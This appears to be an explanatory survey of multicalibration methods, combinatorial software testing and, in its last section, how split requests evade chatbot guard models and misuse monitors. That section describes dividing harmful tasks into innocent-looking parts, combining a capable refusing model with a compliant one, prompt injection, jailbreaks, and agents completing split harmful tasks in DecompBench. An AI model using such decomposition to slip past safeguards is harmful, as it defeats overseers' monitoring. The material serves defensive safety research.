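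The search for a miscalibrated group can still be slow because the general algorithm checks the groups in the class one at a time. A good method for weak agnostic learning, the task that Kearns and colleagues showed to be equivalent to their subgroup audit, can replace this search. Conversely, a fast way to learn multicalibrated models would provide a fast weak agnostic learner, so multicalibration has the same worst-case hardness as the audit.

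### How much data it takes

The original algorithm needs a number of labeled cases on the order of

log(number of groups) / (α<sup>11/2</sup> × γ<sup>3/2</sup>)

The number of groups has little effect on how many samples are required, since going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the requirement. Halving the error tolerance α multiplies it by about 45, and halving the minimum group size γ multiplies it by about 2.8. Multiaccuracy requires roughly log(number of groups)/(α²γ) samples, so halving α only quadruples the requirement.

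Part of the added difficulty comes from reusing the same data. Each correction changes who has which score, so the algorithm's next check depends partly on earlier answers, and it can end up fitting accidents of the sample. Drawing a fresh sample for every correction would avoid this but require far more data. Instead, the algorithm submits its current average prediction for the members of a group who share a score. If that average is close enough to the true rate, the algorithm learns only that. Otherwise it receives a noisy estimate of the true rate. This technique comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without exposing individual records, and it limits how much the algorithm can learn about quirks of the sample.

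*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes how much data the best possible method needs. It measures error as ε, the sum of the calibration errors at all scores, weighted by how many people receive each score. Ignoring logarithmic factors, multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ cases, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration and 1/ε⁷ for the original multicalibration algorithm. Halving ε therefore takes about 8 times as much data for multicalibration, 4 times for ordinary calibration and 128 times for the original algorithm. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) also finds that multicalibration is harder than calibration when a model must predict cases one by one and an adversary chooses the outcomes.

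If the list of groups is short and fixed, a sample size that grows as 1/ε² is enough, because the learner can divide the population into all the cells that the groups define and estimate the outcome rate in each. But each added group can double the number of cells. Covering many groups without estimating every cell in effect raises the requirement to 1/ε³.

The first methods to reach this rate made randomized predictions. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) achieves it without randomness. For large classes, *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives the data requirement as roughly log(number of groups)/ε² + 1/ε³. With ε at 0.05 and constants ignored, the first term is about 2,800 for a thousand groups and 5,500 for a million, and the second is 8,000. The paper also shows that a compromise, in which the model is calibrated overall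 and multiaccurate on every group, can require less data than full multicalibration if randomized predictions are acceptable.

These newer figures look better than they are for small groups because ε limits each group's error multiplied by its share of the population, as the measure in subgroup fairness does. To limit the error to 0.1 for a group that makes up 5 percent of the population, ε has to be 0.005, so 1/ε³ is 8 million.

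### When an ordinary model is already close

If a model is miscalibrated on a group, correcting its predictions there would reduce its squared error, so a model that training has already pushed close to the minimum error should have few such groups. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) develops this idea. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) explains that the theory shows a network with the lowest possible loss is multicalibrated on groups that some smaller network can describe, but doesn't determine how small that network is. Real training also falls short of the minimum loss.

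Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested the question on five datasets of tables, two of text and two of images. They defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups for each and ran correction algorithms more than 40,000 times on the tables alone. They compared the original algorithm and a newer family with *isotonic regression*, an older method that ignores groups and replaces a model's scores with a rising step curve fitted to the outcomes. The calibration error of the worst-off group changed as follows in four cases:

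| Model and data | No correction | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, medical visits | 0.086 | 0.089 | 0.104 |
| Naive Bayes, medical visits | 0.287 | 0.122 | 0.104 |
| DistilBERT, toxic comments | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ResNet-56, product reviews | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.047 |

Naive Bayes is a simple method known for overconfident probabilities, and DistilBERT and ResNet-56 are larger neural networks. On tabular data, models that were well calibrated overall, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression, usually gained little or nothing from multicalibration. Badly calibrated models gained a lot, but isotonic regression often achieved nearly as much. On text and images, the original multicalibration algorithm improved results for the worst-off group in five of six experiments, at best cutting its error from 0.07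 to 0.02.

Correction also uses data that could otherwise train the model. On a set of mortgage applications, results for the worst-off group were best when the researchers reserved 40 percent of the training data for the correction, but overall accuracy was best when they reserved 10 percent. The difference in accuracy was about 2 percentage points. On the medical data, the original algorithm's results are identical for all six kinds of model. This suggests the chosen setting reserved all the data for the correction and left none to train the model, which would also explain why the neural network got worse.

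Not every method that ignores groups works as well as isotonic regression. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) reports a test on census data about laptop computers in which isotonic regression lowered the multicalibration error from 0.047 to 0.032. Platt scaling, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the scores, raised the error from 0.047 to 0.406.

The groups in Hansen and colleagues' study were mostly single attributes, such as "seniors", or pairs, such as "Black women". Their finding that ordinary models are nearly multicalibrated therefore applies to a small class of groups, and the models could have larger errors on combinations outside that class.

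### MCGrad at Meta

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a multicalibration method that Meta uses in hundreds of models. Engineers there struggled to define the groups that needed protection, so MCGrad requires only a list of features. It trains a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones, and includes the model's current prediction among the features. A tree can then select by group and score at once, for example country applicants with scores between 40 and 60 percent. Since the corrections change the scores, MCGrad repeats the process with the new predictions. It stops when the loss on held-out data no longer falls, and if the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

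Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analyze this kind of method. If the trees can shift predictions only for whole groups, the final predictions are multiaccurate. If the trees can also shift predictions for just the members of a group whose scores fall in a certain band, the final predictions are multicalibrated after rounding. But the method doesn't necessarily need less data than standard correction algorithms.

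A list of features still covers only a limited class of groups. MCGrad's default trees have at most five leaves, so one tree can combine at most four conditions, including any on the score. A tree also chooses its conditions one at a time. In the bank example, neither place nor type of employment reduces the error by itself, so only chance variation in the sample would make a tree choose the useful first split.

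Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting from logistic regression and measuring error over a large collection of automatically generated combinations. MCGrad reduced the multicalibration error by 56.1 percent on average, compared with 9.6 percent for isotonic regression and 1.4 percent for the original algorithm. On the short list of groups from Hansen and colleagues' study, which the original algorithm used but MCGrad didn't, the average reductions were 54 percent for MCGrad, 16 percent for isotonic regression and 36 percent for the original algorithm.

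The researchers say these results contradict two of Hansen and colleagues' findings: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that better multicalibration can reduce accuracy. The conflict is smaller than it looks because Hansen and colleagues didn't test MCGrad, and the older algorithm did poorly in both studies. In the newer study, it reduced one measure of accuracy by 5 percent on average. The studies also measure error differently. The newer study's measure divides each group's error by the amount that chance would produce, so the same error counts for more in a larger dataset. MCGrad reduced this measure by 93 percent on a dataset with 3.2 million cases, but by only 2.8 percent on the medical data, which has about 11,000. Hansen and colleagues measured the size of the errors, which doesn't automatically grow with the dataset.

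At Meta, MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling in live tests on 24 of 27 models, and the MCGrad versions replaced the existing ones. On another platform, it reduced log loss, a standard measure of how well probabilities fit outcomes, for 88.7 percent of 120 models. The median reductions were 1.39 percent in log loss and 54 percent in overall calibration error. In a later round, log loss improved for 80.3 percent of 65 models, but overall calibration error rose by at least 26 percent for the worst-affected tenth. The researchers examined some of the failures from the first round and attributed most of them to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data. All these production figures are calculated over each model's full set of cases, so the evidence that MCGrad helps subgroups comes from the public datasets.

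### Reliability scores for language models

A company that runs a chatbot may want to estimate how likely each answer is to be correct so it can attach warnings to doubtful ones. Earlier researchers proposed multicalibrating these estimates by topic, so that an estimate of 75 percent would mean the same for medicine as for law. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* that overestimates and underestimates can cancel out within a topic.

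They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. For computer security questions where the predicted accuracy was between 70 and 80 percent, the average prediction was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent of the answers were correct, so the predictor appeared calibrated. But when the reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0 percent were correct, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest, even though the average prediction for both sets was about 76 percent. The percentages imply small samples, with 17 of 34 and 48 of 53 answers correct, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. As with the bank's constant prediction, the errors within subgroups are hidden, here because topic is the only attribute in the class.

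Fedorova and colleagues therefore added groups based on the reasoning. A language model answered questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty, withdrew an earlier claim or checked a step independently. The correction algorithm then worked through both kinds of group and fixed the worst combination of group and score first. The mean squared error on new questions was:

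| Groups used in the correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original scores) | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Topics and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

The columns show results for four sets of factual questions. Adding the reasoning groups to the topics reduced the error by 4.5 to 15.0 percent, and calibration within topics stayed about the same. Reasoning groups alone did better than topics on three of the four sets. The researchers also report lower error when they used the method to predict whether an answer was unsafe.

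Fedorova and colleagues prove that, for the kind of algorithm they use, adding groups can reduce the error only if the new groups reveal mistakes that the existing groups miss, and even then the error may not fall. The written reasoning can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as it correlates with the predictor's mistakes. But the main results come from a single model, and another model's reasoning may contain different clues.

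### What multicalibration does not promise

Multicalibrated predictions can produce very different error rates across groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecast for ten winter days, made a year in advance. It gives an 80 percent chance of rain every day in one city and 20 percent in another, and it then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. This is about as accurate as a forecast made that early could be. But if a tour operator cancels tours whenever the chance of rain exceeds 50 percent, it will cancel on both dry days in the first city and on none of the eight dry days in the second, so the false positive rates are 100 percent and zero.

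Forcing those rates to match would sometimes mean making predictions worse on purpose. Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population, and a genetic testing company that understated their risk to equalize false alarm rates across groups would not help them. In other cases, the argument for equal rates is stronger. If past discrimination has lowered a group's wages, its members may really be less likely to repay a loan, and an accurate model will carry that disadvantage into new decisions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that deliberate correction may be right in such cases and don't offer multicalibration as a substitute.

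The guarantee doesn't cover groups smaller than γ. Even in a group it covers, a tolerance of 0.1 allows arbitrary predictions for a tenth of the members.

Checking multicalibration also requires recorded outcomes, which are sometimes incomplete. A hospital may have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and a large pool of untested patients. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show how to estimate multicalibration error from such data. Suppose 10 percent of all patients have the disease, and a fifth of the confirmed cases belong to a certain group and score band. Then 2 percent of all patients have the disease and belong to that group and band. If the model's predicted probabilities for that group and band add up to only 1.5 percent of all patients, they are too low. However, the hospital must know the 10 percent figure in advance, and the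 confirmed cases must be typical of everyone with the disease.

Multicalibration protects against some changes in the population. If the bank opens a branch where 70 percent of applicants are salaried city residents and each of the other cells contributes 10 percent, 68 percent of applicants there will repay. The corrected predictions remain right in every cell, and therefore on average, while the constant prediction of 50 percent is 18 points too low. But if a recession cuts the repayment rate of salaried city residents from 80 to 60 percent, the corrected predictions for them will be 20 points too high. Holding out data, as MCGrad does, doesn't protect against this, because the held-out cases come from the same dataset as the training cases. Tax and colleagues warn that after such a change, MCGrad can make a model's predictions worse.

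## Combinatorial testing: covering every small combination of inputs

Subgroup audits and multicalibration mostly rely on cases already collected, which may include too few examples of rare combinations. Software testers can usually create whatever inputs they need, but they can't run every combination. Many therefore aim for *t-way coverage*, where every combination of values of any *t* factors (dimensions the tester can set) appears in at least one test. A *covering array* is a short list of tests that achieves this.

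### All pairs in four tests

Suppose a chatbot has three on/off settings: web search, memory and file uploads. They form three pairs with four combinations each, so there are 12 combinations to cover. Each test sets all three settings and covers one combination from each pair, so covering all 12 requires at least four tests.

To build the array, list the four combinations of search and memory, then turn uploads on only when the first two settings differ:

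| Test | Web search | Memory | File uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations exactly once. If the chatbot crashes whenever search is on and memory is off, test 3 will reveal it, but no test will reveal a crash that happens only when all three settings are on. Every test has an even number of settings on, so a chatbot that fails whenever the number is odd, as in the parity example, passes all four tests but fails on half of the possible combinations.

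### How the number of tests grows

Six tests can cover all four on/off combinations for every pair among ten settings. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Each setting gets a column of six entries, one per test, with three on and three off. There are 20 such columns, which form ten pairs of opposites, and the tester uses one column from each pair, so no two chosen columns are identical or opposite. If no test had the first of two settings on and the second off, the second would be on wherever the first was, and their columns would be identical, since each has three "on" entries. If no test had both on, the columns would be opposites. The same reasoning covers the other two combinations.

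The number of on/off settings that can be tested grows very quickly with the number of tests, so ten tests are enough to cover all pairs of 126 settings. Larger combinations and factors with more values require more tests. These sizes come from Serra and colleagues, *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), and the *Table for CA(4,k,6)* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the U.S. agency where Kuhn and Kacker work.

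| Factors | Values per factor | Combinations covered | Tests | Tests for every full combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Pairs | 6 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 2 | Triples | 13 | 1,024 |
| 34 | 2 | Triples | 33 | 17 billion |
| 10 | 4 | Triples | 151 | 1 million |
| 10 | 6 | Fours | 3,713 | 60 million |
| 20 | 6 | Fours | 6,015 | 3.7 quadrillion |

For *k* factors with *v* values each, the number of tests is roughly proportional to

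*v*<sup>*t*</sup> × log *k*

Covering every combination of *t* factors with *v* values each takes at least *v*<sup>*t*</sup> tests, because any *t* factors have *v*<sup>*t*</sup> combinations of values and a test can contain only one of them. Raising *t* by one therefore multiplies the number of tests by about *v*. The number of tests grows slowly as factors are added, because each test covers one combination for every set of *t* factors. In NIST's table, going from 5 factors to 10 adds 2,085 tests, and going from 10 to 20 adds 2,302. NIST advises testers to keep the number of values per factor below about ten, but says hundreds of factors are no problem.

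Random tests also cover many combinations, but reaching the last few takes many more tests. Kuhn and colleagues report that covering all triples of ten four-valued factors takes 151 tests with an array and more than 900 with random selection.

Some combinations are impossible, which complicates test design. Qin, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, give an example with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases. One browser works on Linux only over a private network, so 34 of the 36 combinations are possible, and nine tests cover every possible pair. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method is fast in every case. Testers generally settle for an array that is small enough.

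### How many factors a failure takes

Covering small combinations is useful only if small combinations cause most failures. Researchers at NIST began to investigate this in 1999 by counting how many conditions had to hold for each reported failure to occur. The guide by Kuhn and colleagues gives the results for six kinds of software, as cumulative percentages:

| Factors needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database | Network security | Aircraft collision avoidance |
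|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 | Not reported |
| Up to 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 | 53 |
| Up to 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 | 74 |
| Up to 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 | 89 |
| Up to 5 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Up to 6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

No failure needed more than six factors. NIST calls this pattern the *interaction rule*: one or two factors cause most failures, and three or more cause progressively fewer. In a separate count of 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable, 93 percent depended on one factor and none depended on more than three.

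*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the sources of some of these figures. The NASA figures cover 329 error reports from the development of a system for storing scientific data. The medical figures come from 15 years of product recalls, but only 109 of 342 recall reports contained enough detail to count the conditions. Some browser and server reports were unclear about which conditions mattered, and the researchers counted the doubtful conditions, so the highest numbers may be overstated.

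The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because a failure that needs eight unusual conditions seldom happens and can go unseen and unreported. The collision avoidance study avoids this problem because researchers planted the errors themselves, but its result depends on the kind of errors they chose. The guide calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

The rule may hold because a faulty line of code causes a failure only when the conditions that lead to it are true, and programmers seldom combine many conditions. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software. About 74 percent involved a single variable and 94 percent involved at most two, although one involved 19. The failures in the table generally needed more factors than this, perhaps because conditions are often nested inside one another.

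### From the rule to near-exhaustive testing

If no failure in a program needs more than *t* factors, tests with t-way coverage will trigger every failure. For a device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each, the 2004 paper estimates that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs, whereas covering every combination of all 20 would take 10<sup>20</sup> tests. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", qualified by "within reason", and says it is not guaranteed to find every defect. In several studies, covering combinations of four to six factors detected every fault that exhaustive testing had found.

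The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The tester knows the largest number of factors a failure can need. Kuhn and colleagues concede that nobody can know this in advance. They suggest looking at the record of similar systems and adding a margin, for example by covering fives if no past failure needed more than four factors.
- Each factor has only a few values. A tester can divide a continuous quantity such as temperature into bands, but then has to assume that the program handles every value in a band the same way.
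- The order of events doesn't matter. An ordinary covering array doesn't test whether doing A before B works when B before A fails.
- The tester can recognize a wrong result. A crash is obvious, but a subtly incorrect answer may not be.
- The list of factors includes everything that matters, and a combination that triggers a failure triggers it every time.

The last assumption usually holds for a conventional program with a known set of inputs. It is much less safe for a language model.

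### Measuring tests that already exist

Testers of ordinary software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. This isn't much use for a neural network, whose behavior depends more on what it learned from data than on branches in its code. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* suggests that input coverage may be the only way to judge whether such a system has been tested enough.

*Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement* (Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker, 2021) defines the measures. Its example has four on/off components, which form six pairs with four combinations each, or 24 combinations in all. The tests contain 19 of the 24, so pair coverage is 79 percent. Two pairs have all four combinations tested, three pairs have three, and one pair has only two, so the minimum coverage is 50 percent. Reporting the minimum is useful because a high average can hide a pair of components that the tests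 barely explore.

In conventional software, the share of value combinations that a set of tests covers predicts how well it detects faults. Qin and colleagues found this by comparing 295,624 sets of tests for eight open-source projects.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, applied the idea to a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its position on a map where a second network placed similar images close together. An image counted as "covered" if every pair of its values occurred in the training data.

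| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images with a new pair |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

New pairs therefore identified harder images, so the measure is useful for choosing difficult tests. Cody and colleagues also report that it helped them choose training data that made a model more robust. But coverage did not guarantee correct readings, and the network misread about half of the covered images at 45 degrees. Initial experiments without the map also found no correlation between coverage and error, because rotation barely changes the other three factors. Coverage can help predict a model's errors only if the tester has chosen factors that affect them.

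### Why the rule may not hold for learned models

A conventional fault is usually deterministic, so one test of the right combination reveals it, but a language model may answer the same prompt well on some runs and badly on others. If a combination fails 10 percent of the time, a single test will miss the problem nine times out of ten, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Estimating the failure rate takes many more runs. Cody and colleagues warn that testing each combination once may be inadequate for machine learning.

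A huge number of prompts fit the description "a long, informal prompt in Hindi," and a model may fail on only some of them, even if it is set to always give the same answer to the same prompt. For a language model, a category of inputs therefore has a failure rate, whereas conventional testers assume that all the inputs in a category behave alike.

A neural network's failures may also involve many factors. The count of branching conditions is a reason to expect few factors in the failures of code that people write, but a network calculates its output from thousands of inputs at once, and its training doesn't limit how many of them can matter together. NIST nevertheless extends the interaction rule to autonomous vehicles, and says that covering combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance. Its example is a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright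 sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. One crash is weak evidence for the rule, especially since the number of factors depends on how investigators describe the scene. They could have added the car's speed or the position of the sun.

Experiments can at least show how well small combinations predict larger ones, and how many failures a covering array finds in practice.

### Predicting three changes from two

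A vision model may cope with blur, poor light or a tilted camera alone, but fail when all three occur together. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) estimates accuracy under several such changes at once from tests that apply only one or two.

Suppose there are three kinds of change, each with five levels of severity plus "none". That makes 216 combinations: 1 with no change, 15 with one change, 75 with two and 125 with three. TestifAI runs the 91 combinations with at most two changes and predicts the results for the other 125.

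If the changes act independently, the tester can predict their combined effect by multiplying. A model that is right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time under three separate changes should be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4 percent of the time under all three together. The tester can check this rule against the measured results for pairs. If every pair fits, Arif and colleagues think the triple probably does too. They expect this inference to hold in realistic cases, although parity is a counterexample. When the changes aren't independent, TestifAI instead uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on the results for one and two changes.

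The experiments tested the random forest on four vision tasks, including traffic signs and road scenes, and on a language task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. More than 90 percent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. But about two fifths of the 216 combinations were in the training data, so as many as a sixth of the unseen combinations could have been off by more than 10 points. In a harder test, on combinations where all three changes were at level 3 or above, none of which the random forest had seen, its estimate of average accuracy was off by at most 10.9 points. The method needed 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs than testing every combination, and training on the small combinations gave better predictions than training on the same number of random ones.

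So in these tasks, small combinations contain a good deal of information about larger ones. But an error of 10 points is too large for certifying a failure rate below 1 percent, though it may be acceptable for comparing two models. TestifAI also predicts average accuracy over a whole dataset, not which inputs will fail.

### Blurred photographs and mistyped questions

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, followed individual inputs instead, testing four small open models on 1,500 questions about photographs. They changed each photograph in five ways, such as blur, and the text of each question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question therefore had 20 versions with only the photograph changed, 20 with only the text changed, and 400 with both changed.

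In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black". It gave the same answer when either the photograph was slightly blurred or the text contained a few character errors, such as a 0 in place of an o. With both changes, it answered "Brown".

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed the original and all 40 single-change tests | 540 | 658 |
| Share of their joint tests that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
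| Share of those questions that failed at least one joint test | 28.7% | 25.8% |

Only about 0.5 percent of the joint tests failed, but more than a quarter of the questions failed at least one. Those questions failed an average of about seven of their 400 joint tests each. An engineer who looked only at the overall failure rate would not know how many questions had a weakness.

Wan and Wang then checked how many failures a smaller set of joint tests would miss. Combining every photograph change with every text change at full strength takes 25 tests. Of the questions that passed all 25, 14.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.4 percent for Qwen3-VL failed at least one of the other 375 tests, including the "Black" question. Using equal levels of both changes takes 100 tests, and the corresponding figures were 8.1 and 7.1 percent. Milder changes can cause failures that stronger ones don't, partly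 because the researchers generated each level separately, so a stronger typing error may fall on a less important word.

They also tried covering arrays, which treated the kind of photograph change, its level, the kind of text change and its level as four factors. Covering all pairs took 25 tests. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that different sets of 25 tests found:

| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
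|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| Changes that most often broke other models first | 80% | 80% |

The arrays beat random choice, but even the best of the 64 did worse than starting with the strongest changes. A pairwise array would always catch a question that fails whenever blur and keyboard errors occur together, whatever their levels. But most of these failures also depended on the levels. Blur combined with keyboard errors was the worst pairing for both Qwen models, yet it caused failures in only 4.0 and 2.4 percent of the tests where each change alone was harmless.

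Which pairs must be covered also depends on how the tester defines the factors. If the 20 altered photographs are the values of one factor and the 20 altered questions are the values of another, covering all pairs requires all 400 tests. If kind and level are separate factors, 25 tests are enough. A tester could truthfully report complete pairwise coverage in either case, so the report should list the factors and their values.

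When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, about 90 percent failed again, while fewer than 1 percent of comparable tests that had passed failed on the rerun, so random variation doesn't explain these results. Grading errors did account for some of the failures, and a manual review of 71 upheld 57. The models have at most 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may have different failure rates.

### Grids of prompts

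Testers can vary the features of a prompt in the same way. Six features with four values each, such as language, topic, length, tone, format and phrasing, give 240 possible pairs of values. Each prompt contains 15 of these pairs, so covering them all takes at least 16 prompts. This method needs few prompts to find a pair that nearly always fails, but it will probably miss one that fails 5 percent of the time. For example, it could reveal that a safety filter doesn't work at all on Hindi text inside a table.

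*STELLAR* (2026) describes a method for testing applications built on language models, including their answers to safety questions. Its grid of features is too large to cover in full, so the paper compares its search method with random choice and with an array based on combinations of four features, counting how many failing prompts each finds within a fixed budget. This count is useful to a developer who wants examples to fix, but it doesn't measure coverage. A search can find many failures in one part of the grid and leave the rest unexplored, while an array spreads its tests out even when most of them pass.

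*TCARD* (2026) uses a designed experiment to find out which parts of a prompt, such as an assigned role, examples or an instruction to self-check, improve a model's accuracy. The experiment uses only 21 evaluation runs and limits how many parts can appear together, because too many instructions tend to confuse a model. The paper notes that one part can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another. A short screening experiment is therefore risky if the tester looks only at each part's average effect. If an instruction helps when the prompt includes examples and does equal harm when it doesn't, its average effect will be zero.

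## Requests that are harmless apart and harmful together

Even a thorough grid of prompts tests only one prompt at a time, and most safety checks on chatbots have the same limit. Many developers test each risk category with its own prompts and also run a *guard model*, a language model that reads a list of forbidden categories and labels each message safe or unsafe.

A monitor built for one kind of threat can be useless for another. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on two threats to AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email. In the first, a user divides a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In the second, prompt injection, something the agent reads contains a malicious instruction. Each monitor's score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a random harmful conversation as more suspicious than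 a random harmless one. A monitor that judged the intent of the requests scored 0.96 on divided tasks but 0.52 on prompt injection, where guessing scores 0.50. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions instead, it scored 0.95 on divided tasks and 0.99 on prompt injection.

### Harm that no single message contains

A *split request* is a harmful task divided into parts that each look harmless when judged alone. For comparison, if the numbers 17, 42 and 8 open a safe, only the full set is secret. Each number appears in countless ordinary messages, and blocking every message that contains 17 would protect nothing. Similarly, a set of messages can be harmful even if no single message in it is.

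A more accurate filter does not solve this problem. If 999 harmless users and one attacker send the same message, a filter that reads only that message has no basis for singling out the attacker, so it can only block all of them, none, or a random share. More data about single messages would not help, because it doesn't show which answers one person will combine.

### What happens when someone splits a task

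The parts of a harmful task can also go to different models. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, asked models to write programs with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, nearly always refused and succeeded on none of the 300 tasks. Llama 2 70B, which anyone can download, usually complied but succeeded only 2 percent of the time. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time. Dividing the tasks but giving every part to Llama raised its rate only to 3 percent, so most of the gain came from combining Claude's skill with Llama's compliance. Mistral 7B gained less, going from 24 percent alone to 50 percent with Claude. GPT-4 graded all the programs.

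Jones and colleagues define misuse for a set of models. At each step, the attacker picks a model and a prompt based on all the answers so far, and succeeds if any output meets a given criterion for harm. The usual safety test is the special case where the set contains one model. A developer's test result can therefore go out of date when another company releases a model, so the researchers recommend testing a model for as long as it is in use.

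Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a harder test in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They looked for questions that weak models get wrong, strong models with safety training refuse, and a strong model without such training can answer. Only 50 of about 4,800 candidate biology questions qualified. GPT-5 got 1 percent of them right when asked directly and about 50 percent when the questions were split. Counting refusals as wrong answers pushed the direct score below what guessing would achieve, which exaggerates the improvement. But splitting lowered scores on questions that models answer freely, which suggests that the improvement came from avoiding refusals rather than from extra computation.

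The researchers also tested how well a guard model could tell the parts of refused questions from the parts of permitted ones. Its AUC was 0.60, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety rules. Training the guard model on examples of the same attacks raised these AUCs to 0.76 and 0.89.

Agents can act on a split request as well as answer it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks, with six parts each on average, in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and messaging. Three guard models, shown each part alone, rated about 97 percent of the parts harmless. People who checked a sample of 150 agreed with the guard models 95 to 99 percent of the time, so the models were not missing harm that a careful reader would see.

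Seven agents then attempted the tasks, whole and split:

| | Whole task | Split task |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, six agents | 88–96% | 6–17% |
| Completed, six agents | At most 3% | 43–68% |
| Refused, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 24% | 2% |
| Completed, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 16% | 32% |

A split task counts as refused if the agent declined any part of it. The agents started each part with no memory of the others, as if the requests came from different accounts. When they failed to finish a split task, they had usually made a mistake rather than refused.

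Guard models could stop some of these tasks by chance. If they flag 3 percent of parts independently, about 17 percent of six-part tasks will contain at least one flagged part. But a harmless project with six similar steps would be flagged about as often.

Combining jailbreak techniques within one prompt is less reliable for an attacker. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 132 ordered pairs of techniques on three models and found that most pairs were no stronger than their parts, though a few were stronger.

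### Judging a reply together with its prompt

A prompt and its reply are the smallest set of messages worth judging together. Anthropic's earlier safeguard against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used one classifier for the prompt and another for the reply. Both classifiers can miss harm that is visible only when the prompt and reply are read together, because some replies make no sense without the question.

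Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*. It reads the prompt, then checks the reply in that context as the model writes it. The existing prompt classifier could do this without special training.

The company compared the systems by inviting people to attack them, a practice called red-teaming. Participants looked for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a serious vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

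| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (separate checks = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
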